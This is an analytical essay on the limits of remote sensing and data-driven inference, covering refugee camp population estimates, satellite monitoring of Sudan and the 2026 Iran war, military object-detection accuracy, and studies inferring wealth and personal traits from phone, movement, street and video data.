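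Ahn and colleagues used population figures from other sources to calculate the shelter area per person, which was 3.74 square metres in 2017, 8.52 in 2020 and 7.33 in 2025. After 2020 the total shelter area shrank slightly while the population kept growing, so an analyst with only images would have concluded that the population had stopped growing. Occupancy can change even when a camp looks the same from above, so older figures can give wrong estimates. Applying the 2020 space per person to the 2025 shelters would have given a population estimate 14% too low, and using the 2017 figure would have given almost twice the true number.

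### El Fasher and Ukraine

El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, fell to the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces on 26 October 2025 after an 18-month siege. Few outsiders could enter, and communications were largely down. The main analysis of satellite images came from Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, which had already published images of burnt villages in Darfur with US State Department funding, according to Sudan War Monitor's *American-funded conflict monitors release report with satellite photos*.

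The lab reported clusters of objects, with discoloured ground around them, that were consistent with human bodies. ABC News' *Blood visible from space in Sudan shows evidence of Darfur genocide* (2025) describes such clusters in residential areas, at a hospital and near army bases. The lab had found at least 31 clusters by the end of October, according to AFP's *New satellite images suggest mass killings persist in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025), and 150 in images up to 28 November, according to Sudan Tribune's *Satellite images show 150 sites consistent with mass graves* (2025). The headlines about blood and mass graves go further than the lab did, since it reported discoloration and clusters of objects. Neither number is a count of bodies or an estimate of how many people fled.

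The lab wrote that much of the population may be "dead, captured, or in hiding", AFP reported. An image of an empty street is consistent with all three, and also with residents having fled. *In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher* reports that the lab narrows down the possibilities by comparing images with online footage, social media and local news. This is sound practice, but it works least well when a city is cut off and few witnesses can post anything. Analysts also depend on satellite operators, who sometimes withhold images of war zones.

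The same article names Ukraine among the places where organisations and journalists rely on satellite images, but displacement there is much harder to estimate from above. Most Ukrainians who fled moved into existing flats and houses or left the country, so there are few new shelters to count. Satellite images of an apartment block's roof do not show how many families live there. Russian strikes on power stations have also darkened cities whose residents stayed, so a loss of light at night does not show that people have left. The International Organization for Migration has estimated displacement within Ukraine by telephoning random samples of people. Checchi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about cities in general. Where displaced people live among residents, somebody has to ask how many people in each building are displaced.

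### Who fled, why, and whether they will return

A tent looks the same whether it houses refugees, seasonal workers or people whose homes have flooded, but aid agencies need to know who is inside. In the Rohingya camps, women and girls make up 51.5% of the population, and in a 2022 survey a quarter of them felt unsafe using shared latrines at night. Agencies learned both facts by counting and asking people. When Ahn and colleagues added the survey result to their model, women's estimated access to water points, latrines and washing cubicles fell to about 27% below men's, a gap they could not have found from shelter maps alone.

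Images rarely show why people moved. A burn scar doesn't show who lit the fire, and a family may have left weeks before the fire because food had run out. The reason matters in law, since a person who crosses a border to escape persecution may qualify as a refugee, while one who crosses to find work generally does not.

Images cannot show whether people intend to return. New roofs in a burnt village may belong to returning residents or to settlers who have taken the residents' land. A government that wants refugees to leave could cite the roofs as proof that it is safe to go home, so analysts who report rebuilding should say that they don't know who is doing it.

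### The Satellite Sentinel Project

Publishing such images can also affect the people in them. The longest-running argument about this concerns the Satellite Sentinel Project, which the actor George Clooney and the Enough Project, a campaign group, launched in December 2010 to help prevent a new war between Sudan and the south, which was about to secede. DigitalGlobe, a forerunner of Vantor, supplied the images, and a team at Harvard University interpreted them. Livingston (2016), in *Digital Affordances and Human Rights Advocacy*, counts 28 reports between January 2011 and June 2012. According to *Grave Oversight*, a podcast on the project, it aimed to warn civilians, document destruction for later investigations and discourage both governments from fighting. It released its reports at midnight so they would reach the morning news in East Africa.

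The Satellite Sentinel Project's reports contained much military detail. In January 2012, *Siege* (2012) warned that Sudan's army was encircling a valley in the Nuba Mountains. A later report, *Chokepoint*, identified an apparent army base in the town of Toroge, on the main route civilians reportedly used to reach a refugee camp. It listed 80 to 90 tent-like structures, infantry fighting vehicles, artillery and what appeared to be tanks.

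Some of the project's findings were contested. In July 2011 it reported three freshly dug areas in the town of Kadugli, each about 26 by 5 metres, and white objects that might be body bags. The US special envoy, Princeton Lyman, citing US intelligence, replied that the same objects had been there before the fighting. The project then released images from June that did not show them, and Livingston knows of no evidence that US officials offered in response. Nathaniel Raymond, the project's director of operations, told The Record's *Tracking atrocities with satellites* that his team once mistook cows for a mass of soldiers heading for a village on foot, until a colleague from an image company corrected them.

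Sudanese troops may have changed their tactics in response to the project's reports. In 2012 Raymond said that they had begun to hide tanks under tarpaulins and wait for cloud before attacking, according to Times Higher Education's *'Anti-genocide paparazzi' monitor Sudanese conflict*. This is the project's own account, and armies have long hidden tanks from aircraft. If Raymond was right, the reports led the army to attack on days when optical satellites could not record it, but did not stop the attacks.

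The Harvard team later assessed its own work in *While We Watched* (Raymond, Davies and colleagues, 2013). The team wrote that it had to weigh the risks of publishing because the warring parties were among its readers. It described no case in which fighters used a report to find civilians or opposing troops, but it had little reliable information from the ground and might never have heard of one. It also found no evidence that the project had changed the calculations of armed groups or foreign governments, and accepted that its backers' open campaign against Sudan's government made the project look partisan. In *The Myth of ICT's Protective Effect in Mass Atrocity Response*, Sandvik and Raymond (2017) argued that there is little evidence that such technology protects civilians, and that it may expose them to new risks and change perpetrators' behaviour for the worse.

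One defence of the project is that it gave accurate warnings. Zapata (2012), writing for the Enough Project in *Brewing Siege*, pointed out that the project had predicted the Sudanese army's invasion of Abyei in 2011, though the invasion happened anyway. In September 2011 the project also warned of an imminent attack on the town of Kurmuk. The army did not attack immediately but took the town that November, and one case is not enough to tell whether the warning delayed the attack.

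The other answer, which Jonathan Hutson of the Enough Project gave to Satellite Today (2013), is that without the images the world would not have known of the evidence of troop movements and war crimes. Raymond agreed with critics that the project had been an experiment on people in a war, but asked whether they would rather have done nothing. Hutson's argument is stronger, and the International Criminal Court did cite the project's reports. But evidence for a court does not have to appear within a day. The project could have delayed publication or left out exact locations and kept most of the evidence's value, while a warning has to be quick and precise to be useful.

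A quick warning also has to reach the people in danger, and the project had no direct way to contact them. It sent its reports to radio and television stations and put them online, where armies could read them too. Publishing locations is riskiest for people who have just fled. Everyone in the area knows where a large camp is, but a few dozen new shelters in a forest may be a secret, and a published map of them could help nearby pursuers more than aid workers who cannot get there.

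## Detecting military activity

The Satellite Sentinel Project photographed tents and vehicles and used the images to warn of what an army would do next. Most military analysis of images similarly infers activity from objects and intent from activity, and the evidence gets weaker at each step.

### From objects to intent

Suppose that an analyst is watching an air base. The work might go as follows:

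1. Software marks everything in a new image that looks like an aircraft.
2. The software or the analyst gives each aircraft a type, such as fighter or tanker.
3. The analyst compares the numbers with earlier images to see what is normal for the base.
4. The analyst explains the change, for instance as an exercise, a move away from a damaged base or preparation for combat.
5. The analyst judges what the commanders intend to do.

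The first two steps are only observation. The third is more reliable when there are more earlier images. In a 2020 article, Maxar (now Vantor) described software that marked combat aircraft at Hmeimim, an airfield in Syria. Earlier detections suggested that aircraft of this type had never been stationed there, so the company called their presence "a change of posture". But the record could show only that no such aircraft was there when a satellite passed.

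Analysts usually need more than images to explain a change. *Satellite warriors*, an article from the optics society SPIE, describes "tipping and cueing", in which analysts use information from one source, such as ship or aircraft tracking, to decide where to look with another. Its main example is Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher who combined a satellite image with other data in February 2022, concluded that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was starting, and posted this a couple of hours before it began. He was forecasting only the next few hours, after months of build-up and public US government warnings, and a forecast weeks ahead would have been much harder.

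Inferring intent is the least reliable step. A government may send the same aircraft to the same base whether it plans to attack or only wants to look threatening, in which case an analyst can't determine its intent from the aircraft alone. The commanders may not have decided yet. Models of intent also rarely have reference data for training or testing, because plans are secret, and when a predicted attack doesn't happen, either the analyst was wrong or the plan changed.

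MizarVision, a Chinese firm that analyses satellite images with AI, says it tracked the American build-up "months in advance" of the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Yet the operation caught Beijing off guard, according to analysts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026), who took this as a sign that Chinese firms overstate their abilities. Alternatively, the firm may have counted the ships and aircraft correctly without being able to tell what they were for.

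### How accurate the detectors are

Benchmarks usually score a detector by average precision (AP), the measure that Quinn and colleagues used for shelters. A detection counts as correct only if the software's box overlaps a hand-drawn box by enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 pixels square and one is off by 2 pixels sideways and 2 down, they share 64 pixels and cover 136. The overlap is 47%, so the detection counts as a miss if 50% is required. The same error with boxes 50 pixels square leaves an overlap of 85%. AP50 requires 50% overlap, while plain AP averages over requirements from 50% to 95%. A detector can therefore find most small objects and still have a low AP on them.

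Even so, detectors score low in conditions they were not trained on. *LiG-DETR* (2026) reports tests on drone images taken in sun, dusk, fog, night and rain, none of which were in the training data. The best detector had an average AP of 29.1%, with 57.1% for large objects and 16.5% for small ones. *SULAND v2* (2026) reports tests of surface-landmine detectors on images from drones and ground robots. Every detector lost accuracy in new conditions. The most robust one fell from 88.0% to 79.9% on AP50, and larger models were not consistently more robust.

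Detectors trained to find vehicles in one region also often fail in another, where roads, vehicle types, light and camera angle all differ. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study partly done at the US Army's research laboratory, reported this problem. Adapting the detector with coarse, easily produced labels raised AP50, a measure of detection accuracy, by 4% to 23% over training in the first region alone. The benchmarks are a poor guide to which regional differences matter most. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that one widely used collection takes its images from too few places and periods to separate the causes.

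Comparing images from different dates adds a further difficulty. *Satellite Image Time Series Semantic Change Detection* (2024) found that land-cover mapping scores fell by 31.9% on one dataset and 10.5% on another when models were applied to new places. Applying them to new dates hardly affected the maps but clearly worsened change detection, which an analyst watching a base needs.

Software is also much better at finding objects than at identifying their type. Innodata, a company that sells training data for AI, asked nine general models from 2024 and 2025 to count aircraft in 300 satellite images and classify them into seven types. The best counted correctly in nearly 88% of cases but got the type right in only about 55%. Newer models may do better, and the company has an interest in showing that models need more training. But *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*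 (2026) also suggests that identifying types is difficult. It tested detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words. Their scores fell most on a dataset with crowded scenes and 37 finely divided types of vehicle, ship and building.

Little open data on military equipment is available, which limits what outsiders can test. The dataset in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026), for example, has 1,700 images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) took models trained on civilian scenes and tested them in a military setting. To make this possible, it merged cars, buses, trucks and tanks into a single class, so a high score would show only that the models find vehicles.

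Armed forces publish little about how accurate their detection software is in real use. The best-known figures, from 2024, are for Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets, which identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Vendors quote higher figures. ICEYE, for example, advertises accuracy above 90% for radar software supplied by the Polish firm SATIM (Oxford 2025, *AI tool accelerates SAR image analysis with automated object detection*). Both kinds of figure can be right, because detectors, like wealth maps, are more accurate in places that resemble their training data.

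An adversary can lower accuracy further by hiding equipment, setting out decoys or attacking the detection software. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) calls this threat counter-AI.

### Searching for rare events

Precision falls with the base rate, as it did for the minority settlements, and hidden military sites are far rarer. Suppose an agency searches 500,000 square kilometres a day in one-kilometre squares, and its software wrongly flags one square in 1,000. That makes 500 false alarms a day. At six minutes each, they take 50 hours to check, more than six analysts can do in an eight-hour day. If one new site appears each month, the analysts check about 15,000 false alarms for every real site, even if the software misses none. If the false alarm rate were a tenth as high, they would still check 1,500.

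Many false alarms recur in the same place, such as a yard full of farm machinery, so software can hide new alerts from places an analyst has already dismissed. But a real site dismissed by mistake then stays hidden for good. Raising the score needed for an alert also leaves analysts fewer alerts to check, but it removes the faint or unusual cases the search was meant to find.

Rare objects are also hard to detect because there are no labelled examples of them. Defense One (2023) described how an entrepreneur, Corey Jaskolski, searched satellite images for the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, using a tool he had trained with one hand-made drawing. This required knowing that the balloon existed and roughly what it looked like, so nobody could make a similar drawing of an installation whose design is secret.

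Watching known sites is easier than searching for new ones, because most of what looks like a warship at a naval base is one. *National Security Space* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, reproduces commercial images that show Chinese aircraft carriers and other ships changing places at a base on Hainan. The report also describes a successful search. In December 2024, a commercial analysis helped the US military identify possible secret airstrips in Ecuador. American officials passed the analysis to Ecuador's government, which investigated and disabled airstrips that drug traffickers had probably used. Ecuador's forces could reach the sites to check them, which is often impossible in a war.

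Checking detections is the bottleneck because it needs things that software can't speed up, such as a new image, a second source or a visit. US intelligence has tested an algorithm that detects where forest has disappeared, to help find new airstrips. A cleared strip could equally be a road or a field, so a person has to check each detection, and faster detection leaves more of them waiting.

### What the US government buys

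GAO examined the Defense Department's purchases of commercial space data from 2021 to 2025. The main buyer of images is the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs U.S. spy satellites. It has a contract worth up to $4 billion with Vantor, Planet Labs and BlackSky, under which it had $438 million available for images in the peak year. The office had up to $119 million a year for commercial radar and $55 million for radio detection.

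The government spent much less on commercial analysis. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which buys analysis for the military and the intelligence agencies, reported its spending only in ranges. Its four categories total at most $150 million a year, and the largest is maps and other basic products. The comparison is rough, because one agency reported available funds and the other reported commitments, and neither figure includes the government's own analysts. Still, it suggests that the government relies on its own staff to interpret most of what it buys.

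The Space Force spent another $123.9 million through an online marketplace between January 2023 and September 2025. Part of this paid for quick reports on events such as population movements and fires. Urgent reports are supposed to arrive within 72 hours, but after a legal review forced a change in the purchasing process, officials expected even those to take four to six weeks. In December 2025 the government approved prices in advance to shorten the wait. Users can usually view the images in the reports but can't process them further, which makes it hard to check the vendor's interpretation.

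Officials also told GAO that they had hesitated to buy because of licence costs, supposed restrictions on use and fear of losing access. A working group could have settled many of these doubts, but those officials did not know it existed. GAO's one recommendation was to make the group better known, and the department agreed. Commercial images have the advantage of being unclassified, so the military can share them with any ally.

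### Satellite images in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases across the Middle East. MizarVision had published its first large set of annotated images of US forces on 20 February, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. An image from 27 February showed about 11 F-22 fighters at an Israeli base. Further releases listed aircraft, ships and missile defences, often with counts by type.

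It is unclear where the images came from. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some appeared to be from Vantor and Airbus. Vantor said it doesn't sell to Chinese entities, and Planet Labs said it had checked and the images were not its own. Hu Bo, a Chinese analyst, told Pekingnology he was "100% sure" they came from American and European satellites, while an American researcher believed the firm bought many of its images from a Chinese operator.

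Whether Iran used MizarVision's images is also disputed. Army Recognition reported that US Defense Intelligence Agency officials believed Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using the firm's data to plan strikes. Other officials doubted that such public tools were a real threat. The OECD's *Chinese AI Startup Publishes Satellite Intelligence on US Military in Middle East* (2026) records later attacks on bases shown in the images, but Iran had known where those bases were for years. In May the United States imposed sanctions on the firm. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* accuses MizarVision of publishing images and another Chinese company, The Earth Eye, of supplying images directly to Iran.

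The evidence for Russian help is stronger, though much of it comes from interested parties. *Russia supplies Iran with cyber support, spy imagery to hone attacks* (Balmforth and Irish, Reuters) describes a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that listed at least 24 satellite surveys of sites in 11 countries between 21 and 31 March, and stated that Iranian strikes on bases and headquarters followed within days. One survey covered Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia shortly before a strike on 27 March that hit an American radar aircraft. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to publicise such a link, but a Western military source and a regional security source told Reuters that their own intelligence also indicated Russia had shared images with Iran. In September, according to the Lithuanian outlet Lrytas (2026), CNN cited two US officials who said the same.

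Satellite tracks are weaker evidence. Kayhan Space, a tracking company, confirmed to Reuters that Russian satellites had passed over the region repeatedly, but said that a pass does not prove the satellite took an image. 凤凰网's *美媒：俄罗斯卫星助力伊朗及其盟友袭击沙特目标* (2026), a Chinese account of an Associated Press investigation, reports that the Geneva firm AURORAH examined 40 attacks on Saudi Arabia by Iran's allies between July and October and found Russian government or military satellites overhead in the days around every one.

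Chance alone could produce a perfect match. If at least one such satellite passes over a given site on 70% of days, and the days are independent, 99.8% of five-day periods will include a pass. There is then a 91% chance that all 40 attacks fall in a period with one, even if nobody ever used an image. To test for this, the firm would have to compare those days with days when no attack took place. Obaid also said that passes over a Saudi oil pipeline became much more frequent in the weeks before an attack on it, which is better evidence if the satellites' normal orbits don't explain the increase. He had advised Saudi officials until 2016. CNN's investigation also quoted him, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East*, so the CNN and Associated Press reports are not fully independent. The Associated Press had other sources, including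 a Saudi official and a senior member of the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that carried out some of the attacks.

Russia therefore probably passed images to Iran, but it is less clear how much they helped. The White House said that no outside support was affecting American operations. Recent images are much more useful for attacking aircraft and air defences that move from day to day than for attacking a runway or a headquarters that has not moved in twenty years, where they add little.

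### Public labels on military maps

An attacker may learn more about a fixed building from a map label than from an image. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, Vandermeersch (2026) examined four large American bases in Kuwait, Jordan and Qatar. Google Maps had dozens of labels for headquarters, living quarters, gyms and fuel points, along with users' reviews and photographs. At one base in Kuwait, Iranian strikes had destroyed a headquarters and a gym that were both labelled. Vandermeersch confirmed the identity of the headquarters by matching its flagpoles and layout to a photograph the US military had published.

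These labels come from people who have been inside the buildings, so a model does not have to guess whether a building is a gym or a warehouse, which can have the same roof when seen from above. Reviews can also show when people gather there.

The investigation does not show that Iran used the labels. Experts told Vandermeersch that the information could have helped, but that Iran also had other sources. Bellingcat chose four of the bases that Iran hit hardest, where some of the destroyed buildings would have labels even if Iran had not used them. Comparing how many labelled and unlabelled buildings of each kind the strikes hit would be a fairer test. Governments can ask Google to blur or remove sensitive material. Neither Google nor the US military answered Bellingcat's questions before publication.

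### Exposing forces and checking governments

Outsiders used the same kinds of images to show that the United States had understated its losses. A Washington Post review found at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 bases (Raw Story, *New satellite analysis reveals massive damage US military sites suffered from airstrikes*). BBC Verify later counted at least 20 damaged American sites in eight countries (IBTimes UK, *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage*). An American official confirmed damage to several aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base after images of the damage appeared online (PBS).

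These findings rest mostly on the stronger steps of the analysis, since readers can check for themselves that a roof has collapsed. Claims about Iran's aims need more care. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an investigator who concluded from the damage that Iran had deliberately struck living quarters to cause mass casualties. Repeated hits on such buildings at several bases make accident unlikely, but American commanders had moved many people out early in the war (Small Wars Journal, 2026), and the images can't show whether Iran knew that.

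A short delay before publication, as with the Satellite Sentinel Project's reports, keeps most of an image's value as evidence. It also protects forces, because an image of parked aircraft is most useful to an attacker within hours or days. But a delay slows those who monitor harm to civilians, as Williams pointed out about a 24-hour delay in free European images (*EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, 2026). Withholding images altogether has greater drawbacks. American restrictions on commercial images during the war did not stop Iran from publishing its own, so the public had to rely more on one side's pictures. Outsiders could still check some of these, as when Bellingcat matched an Iranian satellite image of the wrecked gym with a photograph that American service members had given to CBS News.

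People who live or work near a base share its risks. Early in the war, bombs hit a school next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. New Lines Magazine reported that the school's brightly coloured walls had been visible on Google Earth for years, so a lack of images can't explain the strike. A source told the magazine that the strike was perhaps an American or Israeli mistake, and the US military said it was looking into it. A later strike killed 20 people at an emergency medical base in Shiraz. Using OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit, the magazine's investigators found a military site less than 200 metres away, across a highway. Footage from the next day showed the military site undamaged. The attackers may have confused the two places, but a map cannot show which one they meant to hit.

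## Inferring personal attributes from phones, street images and radio signals

Satellite images rarely support estimates for anything smaller than a village or neighbourhood. Phone companies, app makers and electricity suppliers hold records of individual people and homes, usually for another purpose such as billing, and a model fitted to those records can give each customer a separate score. Call records are also harder to get than Landsat images, which anyone can download, because phone companies can refuse to share them.

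| Source | What it records | Who usually holds it | Smallest unit recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records | Numbers, times and masts for calls and texts; purchases of credit | Phone company | One subscriber |
| App locations | Coordinates and times | App companies and data brokers | One device |
| Street images | Housefronts, shops, parked cars | Mapping company | One address |
| Photos and videos | People, rooms, surroundings | Their owner and social media platforms | One person |
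| Wi-Fi signals | Changes that bodies cause in radio waves | Anyone with a receiver nearby | One person in a room |
| Video of people walking | Body shape and gait | Camera operator | One person |
| Thermal images | Heat from surfaces | Camera operator | One person or building |
| Electricity meters | Power use, often every half-hour | Supplier or grid operator | One home |

### Predicting wealth from phone records

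Call records contain no conversation, but they do show a person's habits. Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015), in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, used billions of such records from Rwanda's largest network as follows:

1. They telephoned a random sample of subscribers and asked 856 of them about their housing and possessions. With each person's consent, they linked the answers to the call history.
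2. A program computed several thousand features for each person, such as how often and at what hours the person called, how many contacts they had, and how far they travelled between masts.
3. A regression that sets most weights to zero kept the features that best predicted a wealth index.
4. The researchers applied the resulting formula to the network's other 1.5 million subscribers, whom nobody had surveyed or asked for consent.

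Some of the useful habits are easy to understand. For example, a poorer caller may ring a richer friend and hang up at once, expecting the friend to call back and pay, which UW iSchool (2016) calls "flashing". Other habits have no obvious explanation, and the program selects them only because they predict the survey answers. In Rwanda, features of people's movements helped predict who owned a motorcycle, while features of their contacts were more useful for predicting wealth.

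Among people not used to fit the model, predicted and surveyed wealth had a correlation of 0.68, so the model accounted for about 46% of the variation. The AUC was 0.88 for identifying refrigerator owners, 0.81 for the poorest quarter and 0.72 for the poorest 5%. If an aid agency picked the 5% of subscribers the model scored as poorest, only about 19% of them would actually be among the poorest 5%, assuming that the scores of the poorest 5% and of everyone else follow bell curves of equal width. The same calculation for the poorest quarter gives about 57%.

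Averages were much more accurate than predictions for individuals. Predicted wealth had a correlation with a government survey of 0.92 across Rwanda's 30 districts and 0.79 across 492 village-sized clusters. Blumenstock and his co-authors say that the gap between towns and countryside partly explains these correlations. They also mapped groups of only 5 to 15 subscribers, but no other data were detailed enough to check that map. The telephone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks, while a typical national household survey costs more than $1 million and takes at least a year.

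Later results have been weaker. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026), Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues ran the same analysis in four countries, with about 2,000 features per person.

| Country | People surveyed | Whom the sample represents | Correlation with asset index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | 4,345 | The whole country | 0.59 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 | The whole country | 0.44 |
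| Malawi | 5,469 | The five largest cities | 0.42 |
| Afghanistan | 528 | Rural households in one province | 0.20 |

As with satellite maps, part of the accuracy comes from distinguishing towns from countryside. When the team used only urban or only rural people from the two national samples, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.51. Phone records still did much better than a baseline that used only each household's location.

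Accuracy depended as much on the outcome being predicted as on the country. Correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.54 for consumption, never exceeded 0.17 for food security, and were about zero for income. Phone habits seem to reflect a person's long-run economic position, so a model based on phone data is a poor way to find families whose harvest has just failed. Data on calls and texts alone predicted outcomes almost as well as all the data combined. Adding survey respondents improved accuracy most up to about 1,000 or 2,000 people, but accuracy was still rising beyond 4,000.

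Phone records also cover a subscriber, who may not represent the whole household. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) describes a study of 535 people in very poor Afghan villages. The call records came from household heads, mostly men, while the main woman in each home answered questions about consumption and assets. Models using the call records predicted both poorly, perhaps partly because of this mismatch, though the villages also had little variation in wealth to detect. People without a phone get no score, so the World Bank's *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting* recommends phone data as a complement to surveys. Togo has nevertheless used phone records to select aid recipients.

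It is less clear how quickly a model that infers wealth from phone data goes out of date. Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, surveyed 505 people in Haiti in 2018 and again in 2021. Predictions from a model fitted to the 2018 answers had a correlation of 0.44 with wealth in 2018 and 0.37 with wealth in 2021. According to the paper's abstract, this model did 15% to 30% worse than one fitted to the 2021 survey, but in the results table the newer model did worse, with a correlation of only 0.32. Wealth was apparently harder to predict in 2021 with any model. The comparison may also have favored the old model, because the researchers seem to have fitted it to the same 505 people whose later wealth it then predicted.

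The Haitian results were worst for the people aid programmes most want to find. In the larger 2018 sample, the rank correlation was 0.37 among urban users and 0.04 among the 124 rural users. Surveyors also lost contact more often with poorer people, who change phone numbers more often. Barriga-Cabanillas and his co-authors suspect that the spread of apps such as WhatsApp, whose calls don't appear in the network's call records, is making the method less accurate.

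### Income and education in movement data

Smartphone apps record positions more often and more precisely than phone masts do. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Mobility Transformer*, used two months of app locations from Boston, Los Angeles and New York. They turned each person's movements into a sequence of the census block groups (areas of 600 to 3,000 residents) where their phone was in each half-hour. They then trained a neural network to predict the next entry in a sequence and to fill in hidden entries.

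To do this, the network needed an embedding for each block group. Places that play a similar part in people's journeys tend to get similar embeddings, because the network can then make similar predictions for them. The training data contained no coordinates, incomes or census figures, but the embeddings still partly predicted residents' education and income. Wu and his co-authors fitted a small second network to the embeddings of half the block groups and tested it on the rest. R² for the share of residents with a bachelor's degree was 0.48 in both Boston and New York, and for median income it was 0.32 in Boston and 0.41 in New York. The embeddings of majority-Black block groups were also more similar to one another than to those of majority-White ones. People with similar incomes often live near one another and use the same shops, offices and stations, which is probably enough to produce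 these patterns.

The researchers split the areas into training and test halves at random, so most test areas had neighbours in the training half, and the scores would probably be lower in a district without any labelled areas. The scores are for areas, but Wu and his colleagues worry that someone who knew the personal details of a few users could adapt the model to infer the sex, age, race and income of the others.

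*What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well that might work, though with simpler methods. The study used a week of phone locations for 5,000 Shenzhen residents, linked to records of their income, sex, age and occupation. It summarised each person's movements in 18 numbers, such as how far they ranged and how regular their days were. Predictions from these numbers had an AUC of 0.71 for having an above-median income, but only 0.55 to 0.56 for being male, being 40 or older, or having a white-collar job. If the scores follow bell curves, a guess about income would be right about 65% of the time and a guess about sex about 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

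These modest scores understate what movement data can reveal. The data cover only one week, and the 18 numbers leave out which places a person visited, such as a clinic or a mosque. Wang and his co-authors also excluded food couriers and taxi drivers, whose jobs might have been the easiest to recognise. For 71% of the people, the community they visited most often was the one recorded as their home. Someone who knows a home address can look up the neighbourhood's income or search for the resident's name, which may reveal more than any pattern of movement.

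The Shenzhen residents had agreed to let apps collect their locations, but nobody contacted them about the study. Future methods may not need training on people whose traits are known. *HiCoTraj* (2025) proposes using language models to infer demographic traits from movement traces by step-by-step reasoning instead.

### Income and deprivation from street images

In the 1890s Charles Booth mapped poverty in London partly by having observers inspect streets, homes and residents' clothing. Suel, Polak and colleagues tried a similar approach with Google Street View in *Measuring social, environmental and health inequalities using deep learning and street imagery* (2019). For each London postcode they took four images covering the full view around the camera. They trained networks to place the surrounding area (about 1,600 residents on average) in one of ten equal groups, from worst off to best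 off, on each of 12 official measures.

In areas left out of training, the predicted and official groups correlated at 0.86 for average income and 0.81 for income deprivation, which measures how many people are out of work or on low earnings. The network put 33% of areas in the correct income group and 72% within one group of it. It rarely confused the richest tenth with the poorest. The correlation was lower for self-reported health (0.66) and crime (0.57), which leave fewer visible traces. The income figures are estimates by the Greater London Authority, so the network may have reproduced some of their errors.

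The correlation of 0.86, though higher than any from phone records, is for area averages, which are easier to predict than values for individuals. If a third of the variation in household income lies between such areas, giving each household its area's estimate would lower the network's r² from 0.74 to about 0.25, below the 0.35 that phone records reached for individual people's assets in Togo.

Across all 12 measures, the networks trained on London images had an average correlation of 0.77 in London but between 0.66 and 0.71 in the urban areas around Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds. Suel's team then adjusted the networks with 1% of the images and labels from each new area, about 500 postcodes, and the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. A city could not make this adjustment without its own statistics.

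Suel, Bhatt and colleagues (*Multimodal deep learning from satellite and street-level imagery*, 2021) added satellite images for London, which improved accuracy on income by 20% for locations with street images. They also mapped a separate prediction for every 3-metre pixel, an area smaller than most houses. The official figures used for training described areas of about 1,600 people, so nobody has tested whether the differences between neighbouring pixels reflect real differences on the ground. Residents had no part in either study, and neither method needs earlier images of the people it describes.

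### Guessing attributes and locations from photos and videos

Vision-language models are general AI models that answer questions about images and text. Unlike Suel's networks, they don't need to be trained separately for each attribute. For *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China, who had already published them online. They asked models from 2024 and 2025 to guess seven facts about the person who made each video. Sixty human judges did the same for ten videos each, covering about 100 different videos in all. The paper concludes that the models were "superhuman".

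That conclusion depends on how the study counts "unknown" answers. The models were allowed to give them, and the accuracy figures leave them out. When GPT-4o mini named an occupation, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 30% for the judges. But it named one for only 3.5% of videos, so it was right on about 3% of all videos. The table shows the same adjustment for Alibaba's qwen-vl-max, one of the models that answered most often. The last two columns count "unknown" as a failure to find the fact.

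| Attribute | Model: right when it answered | Model: right, of all videos | Human judges: right, of all judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 79% | 59% | 67% |
| Age group | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| Marital status | 67% | 24% | 48% |
| Education | 36% | 25% | 38% |
| Occupation | 35% | 27% | 30% |
| Income group | 18% | 14% | 23% |
| Place of residence | 37% | 28% | 21% |

This model found more than the judges did only for place of residence. Other models in the study beat the judges on education, income and occupation, but by at most three percentage points. There were six income groups, so random guessing would score about 17%. A cautious model can still be useful to someone who searches millions of videos and needs only the easy cases, and newer models may do better.

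*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) found a similar order of difficulty with invented social media profiles. Adding images raised the average score for sex from 19 to 93, while every model scored below 6 on income. Because the profiles were invented, these scores may not apply to real users.

General models have made the clearest progress in inferring location. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with specialised tools that learn from, or search, millions of photos with known locations. In one widely used test with photos from Flickr, 75% of the test photos came from people whose other photos were in the specialised tools' training data, as did 98% in a test with street scenes. The tools could therefore locate a photo partly by recognising the photographer from the camera, habits and region that the person's photos had in common.

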